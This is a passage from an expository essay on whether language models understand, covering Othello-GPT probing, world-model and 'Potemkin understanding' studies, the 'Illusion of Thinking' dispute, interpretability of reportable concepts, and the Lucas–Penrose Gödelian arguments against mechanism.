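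When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It had learned to explain addition from text in which people describe the school method, but had learned to add separately. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used. People also misreport the reasons for what they do. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had shoppers choose between identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the right, but said they chose it for its quality. The model's mistake shows that a fluent explanation can be invented, but it doesn't show that the model fails to understand addition, because it is possible to be good at a method and still describe it wrongly.

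### A board inside Othello-GPT

Bender and her colleagues denied that language models use a model of the world. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested the general idea on a very small world, the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board, and one disc may change colour many times.

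Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small relative of GPT-3, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3", with no board or rules. Given the start of a new game, the model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data, but the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

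They then looked for the board with a probe, a small separate program trained to predict some fact from the activity inside a model. Using Othello-GPT's activity, their probe predicted whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Because a probe may compute much of the answer itself, they also trained one on a network with random parameters. Its error rate was 26.2 per cent, and the difference is due to what Othello-GPT had learned.

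A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model might not use it. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the model's activity until the probe showed one square as having changed colour, then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. For boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards could not have appeared in the training games, so the result is strong evidence that the model does more than summarise past games.

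Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to read the board from the model's activity. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A much simpler probe for this distinction was up to 99.6 per cent accurate, and adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activity could change how it represented a square. Because the simple probe has little capacity to compute the board itself, its success strengthens the case that the model does so.

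Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model. They compared the models' internal states directly, without probes, and found that these had very similar structures. With the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time, but when they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. Yuan and Søgaard present their results as a counterexample to Bender and Koller, who used the octopus to argue that form alone cannot teach meaning. A defender of the octopus argument can reply that the similarity is between networks that all learned from lists of moves, so it doesn't connect any of them to a physical board.

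### What probes and interventions establish

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the Othello result to hearing someone call out legal moves in a game you are playing, and finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. You would conclude that the caller was using the grid to keep track of the game. The comparison is apt, but it can suggest more than the experiments support.

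Probes can mislead even when they score well. Researchers have trained probes to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. Millière and Buckner report that when Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested such probes on the negations of the original statements, the probes did worse than chance. The probes had, in effect, matched a surface pattern that went along with truth in the training examples.

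An intervention gives better evidence because it shows that changing a state changes the output in the expected way. But it doesn't establish that the state is about the Othello board. A state can be about something only if it can be wrong about it, and Millière and Buckner argue that this requires a theory of what the state is supposed to track. Training could provide the standard if it selected the state for tracking the board, as in Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of grounding. Someone who thinks only conscious beings have original intentionality would reject that theory, and further measurements of Othello-GPT would not change their mind.

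A successful intervention does not reveal a model's whole method. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, Othello-GPT often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, simpler rules that need only part of the board may be enough to find the legal moves. Yet interventions on the model's internal representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, so it appears to use more than one method at once. Later work suggests that the model also works out the board using what Millière and Buckner call a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right answer.

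Whether this amounts to a world model depends on the definition. Millière and Buckner start from a minimal one, which requires that an internal structure mirror the structure of some domain and that the system's success depend on the match. Othello-GPT seems to qualify. A stricter definition might also require the model to be consistent throughout, or require the system to use it to try out future moves, as Craik suggested people do. The evidence that Othello-GPT meets these further requirements is either missing or points the other way.

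### Wrong maps and wrong laws

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested for consistency by training models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always proposed legal turns and usually found a valid route. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which ran over other streets at impossible angles.

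The defects made it harder for models to recover from detours. When Vafa and colleagues gave a model a 1 per cent chance of being forced off its chosen route at each turn, the share of journeys that one model completed fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. A model trained on random journeys did much better than those trained on efficient ones, probably because its training data included many more wrong turns. The weakness therefore depends partly on the training data and is not a fixed limit of such models.

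In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which can be calculated from Newton's law of gravity. The forces it predicted matched no sensible law, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Kepler also predicted orbits accurately without knowing about gravity, so accurate predictions do not prove that a model understands why planets move as they do.

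These results fit with Othello-GPT better than they first appear to. In the 2025 study, Othello models that had to reconstruct a board often made errors that left the legal next moves unchanged, because training on next moves had preserved the distinctions that mattered for predicting them. Similarly, a map of the London Underground shows accurately which station comes next but is useless for judging walking distances. People's mental maps have errors too, and many Americans wrongly believe that San Diego is west of Reno. But a taxi driver with a patchy mental map can usually get around a closed street, whereas Vafa's models are weakest when something unexpected happens, which is when understanding ought to help most.

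### Potemkin understanding

Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, including Vafa, found a failure closer to ordinary language. Their *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of biases. One model correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether the word rhymed, it answered that it didn't.

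The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still failed 40 per cent of the time when they had to write or edit an example of the concept. When they had to say whether something was an example, their failure rate was 55 per cent, but the researchers had scaled this figure so that guessing would score 100 per cent. The models were therefore wrong in a little over a quarter of these cases.

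Mancoridis and colleagues point out that an exam has only a few questions, and examiners assume that someone who answers them well can deal with the rest. This works for people because they usually misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. If models misunderstand in other ways, a good exam result doesn't support the same conclusion about them. The models resemble Brooks, the law student who could recite a case but not use it. If understanding is an ability, the models did not fully understand these concepts.

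A language model may know what rhyme is but be poor at detecting it, as a deaf reader might be, because it receives words as tokens, with no sound and often without separate letters. This doesn't explain the errors in game theory, but even there the models applied the concepts correctly in most cases, which they couldn't have done just by recalling a definition. The results are therefore better evidence of patchy understanding than of no understanding.

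### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested whether writing out their reasoning before answering gives models a general ability to solve problems. They used puzzles they could make harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all.

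On easy puzzles, models without the extra reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on the hardest. More surprisingly, as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi also made little difference, even though they then only had to follow it.

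Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with the help of a Claude model. He pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three had no solution, yet the Apple researchers had counted the models' answers as failures. He also argued that the lists of moves were too long for the permitted output, and that models could write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Lawsen later said he had intended the piece as a joke and it contained mistakes.

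Readers can use the table to judge the argument about length. Its figures are for a hypothetical model that uses ten tokens a move and gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time. The Apple researchers allowed 64,000 tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically none |

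On these assumptions, the length limit explains why the models failed with 15 disks but not why they were already failing with ten. Occasional mistakes may explain more, because a model with the same tiny error rate on every move would usually succeed with eight disks and almost never with 12. A sudden collapse in the score therefore doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. Most people who understand the puzzle would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves. But occasional mistakes don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

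In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests. When they used only river crossings that have a solution, the models solved cases with more than 100 pairs of travellers. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages. So the river-crossing result came from a fault in the test design, while the Tower of Hanoi result was at least partly due to a real weakness in models of early 2025. The models' written reasoning is doubtful evidence either way, since Millière and Buckner cite findings that the validity of its steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right.

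Millière and Buckner also cite a clearer case of a model learning an abstract rule. Researchers trained a small model to follow chains of assignments in simple programs, such as "a = 5, b = a, c = b", and give the value of the last letter. The model relied on shallow shortcuts early in training, but later developed a general mechanism that traced the chain step by step, whichever letters and numbers appeared. Learning from statistics can therefore produce an abstract rule, though a model trained on ordinary text may not use one so consistently. In one study of syllogisms, language models had a general mechanism for drawing conclusions, but what they had learned about the world could override it when a valid conclusion was false.

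### Concepts that a model can report

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied the concepts that several Claude models at Anthropic use while writing. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a model's internal activity would affect the probability of each word, now or later in the text. They average these estimates over 1,000 texts to find the words that a given internal state generally makes the model more likely to write, including words it isn't about to write in the current text.

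In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the internal pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

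Gurnee and colleagues also compared the part of a concept's representation that the lens picks out with the rest of it. That part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, but when they swapped it alone, the new word was among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, against 5 per cent when they swapped the rest. When they suppressed these reportable states, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

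Surface statistics alone cannot easily explain these results, because "nine" appeared in neither the instructions nor the output. The results may also help explain the model's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59. If a model cannot report most of what it does, its description of its method has to come from training text about people's methods. This explanation is a conjecture, because the two studies used different models and methods.

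### Why awareness remains open

Gurnee and colleagues compare the reportable states to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes information conscious by broadcasting it to many specialised processes at once. They stress that the brain's workspace depends on signals that travel back and forth, while a language model passes activity through its layers in one direction for each token and has no obviously separate processors that compete for access. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, discussed the work with Anthropic while it was in progress, and the researchers extended it partly in response to their questions. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes that exchange.

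The experiments measure access, meaning the availability of information for reasoning and report. Whether access feels like anything is a separate question, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on it. Scientists who study awareness in people usually begin with what people report. A language model's reports of experience are much weaker evidence because, as with its answers about a sonnet, it learned from people who wrote about such things. Replacing "Soccer" with "Rugby" shows that some reports depend on internal states, but not that those states are conscious.

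A functionalist who accepts global workspace theory could count the results as some evidence of awareness. Searle and Penrose could accept the same results and still deny that the model is aware, because every state a probe can read is the result of a computation.

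## Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument against mechanism

Searle allowed that a computer might write everything a person writes, but Lucas argued that it could not, because for every machine there is a truth of arithmetic that a person can produce and the machine cannot. He was arguing against mechanism, the thesis that some Turing machine could produce exactly the mathematics that an idealised human mind can. His argument depends on two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

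### Formal systems and the incompleteness theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences, called theorems, from them. A computer must be able to check whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. For example, a tiny system might have the axiom "0 is even" and a rule for deriving "n + 2 is even" from "n is even". Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, has axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, and the principle of mathematical induction.

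A program can list all the theorems of a formal system by working through every possible proof. Conversely, for any set of sentences a program lists, there is a formal system whose theorems are exactly those sentences and their consequences. Limits on formal systems are therefore also limits on what Turing machines can list.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence. A system is sound if all its theorems are true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can prove false sentences.

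Gödel gave each formula and each proof a code number, which turns statements about what a system F can prove into statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence G(F) that is true exactly if F does not prove it. Suppose F did prove G(F). F can do enough arithmetic to check that proof, so it would also prove that G(F) has a proof, which contradicts G(F). So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is true. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, gives the exact conditions for both theorems, which apply to any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic:

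- First theorem: if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F). If F is also ω-consistent, it does not prove the negation of G(F) either.
- Second theorem: if F is consistent, it does not prove the arithmetical sentence that expresses its own consistency.

An ω-consistent system never proves that some number has a property while also proving that 0, 1, 2 and every other particular number lack it. J. Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence that F can neither prove nor disprove as long as F is consistent, even if it isn't ω-consistent. Systems much weaker than Peano arithmetic are also incomplete. But the theorems don't apply to the set of all arithmetical truths, because no program can check whether a sentence belongs to it.

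A consistent system can be unsound. For example, adding the negation of G(F) to F as a new axiom produces a consistent system, because F does not prove G(F), but the new axiom is false.

### The same limit in terms of halting

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose gave a shorter proof that uses computations instead of sentences. Some computations never stop. For example, we can prove that a search for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will run forever. Let A be a procedure for establishing that computations never stop.

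The computations that take one number as input can be numbered, and C_q(n) is the qth of them applied to the number n. The procedure A takes q and n as inputs, and if A(q, n) stops, this counts as a verdict that C_q(n) never stops. A is sound if its verdicts are always true, even if in many cases it runs for ever and gives none.

1. Consider the cases in which q and n are the same number. If A is sound and A(n, n) stops, then C_n(n) never stops.
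2. A(n, n) depends on a single number, so it is one of the numbered computations. Suppose it is the kth, so that A(n, n) is the same computation as C_k(n) for every n.
3. Now let n be k. A(k, k) is the same computation as C_k(k).
4. If C_k(k) stopped, A(k, k) would stop too, and by step 1 C_k(k) would never stop. This is a contradiction, so C_k(k) never stops.
5. A(k, k) therefore never stops either, and A gives no verdict on C_k(k).

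Anyone who follows the proof and knows that A is sound knows something that A cannot establish. Someone who doesn't know that A is sound can't draw this conclusion, because an unsound A might stop on this case and give a false answer. The earlier proof about the halting problem showed that no program settles every case. This proof applies even to a program that gives no answer in most cases, and it shows how to find a case that the program misses.

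### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas later did. Koellner (2018) reconstructs his reasoning in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. Let K be the set of all sentences that an idealised human mind could prove, and assume that they are all true. Suppose some formal system F proves exactly the sentences in K. Then F is sound, so by the first theorem there is a truth that F doesn't prove. The idealised mind can't prove that truth either, nor can it prove its negation, which is false.

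Gödel called a question absolutely undecidable if no proof that a human mind could conceive would settle it. He concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are absolutely undecidable questions, or both. Such questions would include whether certain equations have solutions in whole numbers.

Gödel thought each alternative counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it seems to be more than the brain, which he took to be a finite machine. If there are absolutely undecidable questions, mathematics seems not to be our own creation, since he held that a creator must know all the properties of what he creates. The second inference is doubtful, because people invented chess without knowing who would win a perfectly played game. Gödel himself believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no question is absolutely undecidable, but he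 did not claim to have proved either.

Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact", but most logicians who accept it do so only for an idealised mind. An actual mathematician proves a finite number of theorems in a lifetime, and a program could print them all. Many sentences of arithmetic are too long for anyone to read, so it is trivial that some questions are undecidable for actual people. The logician William Reinhardt proved a version of the disjunction from precise assumptions, but he assumed that the mind knows every truth of logic, including some with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Koellner, who reports the result, doubts that the idealisation makes sense.

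Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, rejects even Gödel's disjunction, because he thinks there is no definite collection of sentences that "the human mind" can prove. Mathematicians disagree about axioms. A mathematician who is certain that some enormous infinite set exists can also be certain that set theory with an axiom asserting its existence is consistent, while a more cautious colleague seems to have no way of knowing this. People's abilities also change as they learn from others. Avron doubts that Archimedes, working alone, would have discovered Gödel's theorems even if he had been immortal.

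Avron's examples count against calling the disjunction an established fact about people. They don't affect the conditional claim that the disjunction holds if there is a definite collection K and everything in it is true.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, claimed to prove the first alternative outright. His argument runs:

1. What a machine can produce as true corresponds to the theorems of a formal system F.
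2. An adequate model of the mind must be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, such a machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
4. A mind can see that G(F) is true.
5. So the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.

Since the argument applies to any machine that anyone proposes, Lucas concluded that mechanism is false.

He supported the first premise by pointing out that a machine has a definite number of parts, and so a definite number of types of operation and initial assumptions. If each operation were represented as the application of a rule, the record of the machine's work would be a formal proof. Adding chance makes no difference, because a machine that chose its next step by counting how many radium atoms decay in half a minute could still choose only among steps that its rules allow.

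The second premise requires very little mathematics. In a later defence, *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect*, Lucas (2003) asked why we should believe that a machine represents a graduate if it can't pass O-level maths, the exam English pupils used to take at about 16.

A mechanist may respond by adding G(F) to the machine as a new axiom, but the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Programming the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever doesn't help either, because a finite rule specifies the whole series, and the system that includes the rule has yet another Gödel sentence.

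Turing had remarked in 1950 that a person who catches out a machine in this way beats only that one machine, and that some other machine might answer correctly. Lucas replied that a mechanist has to name a single machine that can do everything a mind can, so he needs only to find a fault in whichever machine the mechanist names, not to beat all machines at once. This is a good answer to Turing if a mind can find the fault every time, which is the fourth premise.

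### Whether we can see that G(F) is true

The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. The machine can prove this conditional too, as can any system that includes Peano arithmetic. To do better than the machine, Lucas has to know that F is consistent.

Few mathematicians doubt that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but a system proposed as a model of the mind might be much harder to judge. Koellner gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, added as an axiom. This system is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true, so anyone who could tell whether it is consistent would have solved a problem for which the Clay Institute offers a million dollars. An idealised mind might be able to do this. But no Turing machine can tell, for every formal system, whether it is consistent,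 so if Lucas assumes that the mind can, he has assumed his conclusion that the mind is not a machine.

Cheng presents a result by the logician Stanisław Krajewski that sharpens the difficulty. Suppose Lucas answers mechanists with a mechanical procedure that, for every consistent machine, supplies a sentence the machine does not produce. Then the sentences he supplies are, taken together, inconsistent. If they were consistent, a machine that listed them and their consequences would also be consistent, and his procedure would have to supply a sentence missing from that list. But the list contains every sentence the procedure supplies. Lucas can avoid this inconsistency by leaving some consistent machines unanswered, which would leave mechanism unrefuted, or by answering in a way that no mechanical procedure captures, which would require the very ability he set out to prove we have.

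Lucas replied to Putnam that the second theorem rules out only a proof of F's consistency within F, so a person can still argue for it informally from outside F. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic using a principle from outside arithmetic. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports that Lucas acknowledged that the wider principles must be consistent too, and that this can be questioned. It is also unclear how people could step outside their own minds in the same way.

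Lucas also argued that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. Even if he is right, the assumption may still be false. A machine could also rely on its own consistency in practice without being able to prove it.

### Inconsistent and fallible machines

Putnam also suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, so the argument would not apply to us. Lucas answered that people do contradict themselves, but that their contradictions are more like a machine's breakdowns than its normal operation. He argued that we give up a contradiction when we notice it and are not willing to assert just anything, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm any sentence.

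This answer assumes that the machine uses ordinary logic and derives every consequence of what it accepts. In paraconsistent logics, a contradiction does not imply every other statement. A contradiction can also go unnoticed. Lucas gave the example of early set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent. The mathematicians who had accepted it did not assert that 2 + 2 = 5, but that was no evidence that their principles were consistent.

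Turing had said in a 1947 lecture that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, but that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to one that is allowed to make mistakes. In 1961 Lucas considered a machine of this kind, proposed by the logician Hartley Rogers. It would adopt unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas answered that if the machine adopts new axioms by definite rules, one can construct a Gödel sentence for the system that includes those rules, and that if it adopts them at random, it won't behave intelligently.

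His answer overlooks the effect of letting a program withdraw statements. Gödel's theorem concerns a program that only adds statements to a list. A machine could instead label every computation as running forever, run them all a few steps at a time, and change the label of any that stops. Each label is eventually correct, including the one for C_k(k), the computation on which a sound procedure can't give an answer. Penrose's proof doesn't apply because the machine never gives a final answer and can't determine which of its current labels will last.

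Nobody would say that this machine understands why C_k(k) never stops, but the example shows that Lucas's argument requires minds to have mathematical knowledge they will never have to retract. He can say that we have such knowledge when we follow a proof. But he also granted that we can never be completely certain we won't have to rethink our mathematics, and a mechanist could describe the mathematical community as a machine that corrects itself much as this one does.

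### A sentence Lucas cannot assert

Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel: A Reply to Mr Lucas*, compared Lucas's argument to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas could consistently assert it, it would be false, so it seems that he can't and that the sentence is true. Everyone else can say so without difficulty, but this doesn't make Lucas a different kind of thing from them. Whiteley was arguing that people may have blind spots similar to those of machines.

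Lucas's *Retrospect* suggests a reply to Whiteley. Lucas wrote there that we can dismiss the liar paradox, "This statement is untrue", because we don't know what the statement is until someone has made it. Gödel's sentence avoids this problem because it is a statement of arithmetic. Whiteley's sentence is closer to the liar paradox, and it isn't clear what consistently asserting it would involve.

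In 1990, J. E. Martin and K. H. Engleman defended Lucas in another way. They argued that Lucas can see that Whiteley's sentence is true, even though he can't assert it, because he understands how it traps him. But if someone can know a truth without being able to assert it, then a machine's inability to produce G(F) as a theorem may not show that it fails to recognise G(F) as true.

Whiteley's sentence therefore doesn't prove that Lucas has a blind spot in arithmetic. But if Lucas is a consistent machine, the Gödel sentence of his own system is such a blind spot. To show that he has none, he would have to work out which system he would be if he were a machine and recognise that its Gödel sentence is true.

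### A machine that does not know which machine it is

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected that Lucas might be unable to construct G(F). Doing so requires a complete description of F, and a formal system that matched the human mind might be too complicated for any person to comprehend. Benacerraf thought Lucas could conclude at most that either no formal system captures all human ability in arithmetic, or people cannot comprehend the one that does.

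Lucas replied that a mathematician faced with such a machine "could be helped" by others. If they pointed out that G(F) was true, he could see it for himself rather than take their word for it. This answers the worry about size, but more calculation would not show him or his helpers that F is sound, and without knowing that, they can't conclude that G(F) is true.

Avron imagines Lucas learning, from experiments or from his creator, that a certain formal system proved exactly what he could have known at some earlier time. Lucas could then accept the system's Gödel sentence. But he would be relying on information about himself that he lacked at the earlier time, so this wouldn't show that his earlier mind surpassed the system.

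Gödel recognized in 1951 that a single finite rule might produce everything the human mind can prove. He claimed only that we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything the rule produced was true. If such a rule existed, he said, we would mistake our inability to understand ourselves for a sign that the mind has no limits.

### What the theorems imply about mechanism

Koellner states exactly which mechanist claims Gödel's theorems rule out. He makes generous assumptions about the idealised mind, so that Lucas can't object that they are too weak. The mind knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, every truth of logic, and whatever follows from what it knows. It is never wrong, and when it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Koellner adds standard principles about truth and reports results by Reinhardt and another logician, Timothy Carlson, on three claims.

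| Claim | Consistent with the assumptions? |
|---|---|
| Some Turing machine produces exactly the mathematics that the mind can prove | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some Turing machine does this | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular Turing machine that the mind knows does this | No (Reinhardt) |

The last two claims are easy to confuse. Before a raffle, someone can know that one of the tickets will win without knowing which. In the same way, an idealised mind could know that it was equivalent to some Turing machine without knowing which one.

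Lucas's reasoning supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew, namely that if the mind knows a formal system to be sound, it can prove something the system cannot. This rules out the last claim in the table but not the first, which is all a mechanist needs. The first claim is consistent with Koellner's assumptions, so no valid argument from those assumptions alone can refute mechanism.

The results show that mechanism is consistent with the assumptions, which doesn't make it true. But reviving Lucas's argument requires an assumption he did not state, and Koellner finds it hard to see what that would be. The results don't cover Penrose's second argument, which uses a stronger notion of truth.

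### Why the critics disagree

John Burgess, a philosopher of mathematics at Princeton, has written that logicians today seem to agree that Lucas's argument is fallacious but not on where the fallacy lies. Lucas took encouragement from this disagreement, writing in his *Retrospect* that each critic attacks a different point and accepts the points that the others attack. If the critics were right about everything they accept, the argument would have no flaw.

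Critics who disagree about the argument's most important flaw may all have found real flaws. Avron thinks the argument contains several clear mistakes. Hazen (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a message to a mailing list for logicians, says that critics make different points partly because they are replying to different versions of the argument.

Gödel told the logician Hao Wang that if a computer were equivalent to our mathematical intuition, which he thought highly unlikely, we would either not know its exact specification or not know that it works correctly. Benacerraf's objection to Lucas raises the first possibility, and Putnam's raises the second, since we may not know that the machine is consistent. A mechanist needs only one of these to be true and doesn't have to say which.

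## Penrose's two arguments that mathematical understanding cannot be computed

Penrose agrees that Gödel's theorem alone does not refute mechanism. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued that the remaining ways to defend mechanism are implausible, then gave a second argument meant to rule them out. Penrose (1996) replied to nine commentaries on the book published in the journal *Psyche*. He recalled that as a graduate student at Cambridge in the early 1950s he had held a view close to strong AI and had worried that some mathematical truths might be beyond human reason. He was relieved when he learned the details of Gödel's theorem in a logic course, because he took it to establish that people can go beyond any fixed set of rules they have reason to trust.

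### A sound algorithm that nobody could recognise as sound

Penrose's first argument starts from his proof about computations that never stop. If mathematicians know that a procedure for identifying such computations is sound, they also know of a computation that never stops but that the procedure misses. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using an algorithm they could know to be sound. He noted that none of his nine critics disputed this.

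If mathematicians use an algorithm all the same, there are three possibilities:

- It is sound, and people might even come across it, but they could not see that it is sound.
- People could never find out what it is.
- It is unsound.

Penrose accepted that all three are logically possible, but he did not find any of them believable.

Penrose gave the name T to a sound algorithm that people could find but not recognise as sound. For simplicity, he considered only statements that a given computation never halts, which he called P-sentences. Goldbach's conjecture is equivalent to one, because it is true exactly if a search for a counterexample never halts. T would produce all the P-sentences that people can in principle see to be true, and no others.

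Suppose T consists of axioms and rules. People can see that each axiom is true, since T captures what they can see. They would hardly rely on rules that they found "fundamentally dubious", so they can also see that each rule leads only from truths to truths. But then they can see that T is sound, which contradicts the assumption that they cannot.

Chalmers replied that a computation that matches human reasoning need not consist of axioms and rules that anyone could check. It might be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes a statement as input, runs for a long time and outputs "yes" or "no". Like any program, the simulation has a corresponding formal system, but one of that system's "rules" might be as complicated as the simulation. People who examined the rule would be unable to tell whether it was valid, which is different from finding it dubious, as they would a bad argument. A neural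 network such as GPT-3 doesn't break down into axioms and rules of inference either.

Chalmers suspected that the same difficulty could arise even for a program built on logic. A mathematician who keeps adding Gödel sentences to Peano arithmetic can combine the infinitely many resulting systems into one and start again. To keep going, she needs ever more complicated ways of counting past infinity, and eventually she can't tell whether a proposed way of counting makes sense. A program might capture everything she can do up to that point, but to see that the program is sound, she would have to recognize that the next way of counting makes sense, which she can't do.

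Penrose replied that he had meant the kind of algorithm logicians might seriously consider, and that T could be put into that form if necessary. This doesn't answer the objection, because putting T into logical form would not make its rules simple enough to check.

Penrose also asked how T could have arisen. T would have to answer questions that go beyond Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of modern mathematics. For example, mathematicians who trust that theory also accept that it is consistent, but a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Such questions did not affect whether our remote ancestors survived. Penrose proposed that natural selection had favoured a general ability to understand, which people later applied to mathematics, and that this ability is not computational. A mechanist can accept this account without the claim that the ability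 is not computational. The account explains our mathematical ability by the generality of understanding, and a computational ability can be general too.

The algorithm might also be one that people could never discover. Penrose responded by imagining robots that learn mathematics. He argued that we would not need to understand a mature robot's program, because if we knew how the robots learned, we could in principle construct a formal system that covers everything they would ever firmly assert. But we could know exactly how the robots learn, and construct that system, and still have no proof that everything in it is true.

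### Mistakes and the mathematical ideal

One objection to Penrose is that mathematicians make mistakes, so the algorithm they use may be unsound. Penrose answered that mistakes can be corrected, and that his argument concerns what mathematicians could in principle see to be true, which is the ideal against which they correct their mistakes. One critic had mentioned Alfred Kempe, whose faulty proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for over a decade in the nineteenth century. Penrose considered this a typical correctable error. Mathematicians found the mistake, and an idea from Kempe's attempt became part of the proof that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in 1976.

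Penrose went too far when he warned that the whole of science would collapse if our mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound. Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive arithmetic from logic turned out to be inconsistent, but nobody had to stop trusting arithmetic, because that trust had never depended on Frege's axioms. Our most ambitious principles about infinite sets might likewise contain a flaw that never affects the mathematics used to build bridges.

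Chalmers chose not to rely on human error, partly because he had some sympathy with the idea that people have a sound underlying competence, even if they don't always live up to it. He also thought that a mechanist who relied only on error would concede too much, because it would follow that no sound system could match our competence in arithmetic, and that we see the truth of Gödel sentences only because we are unsound.

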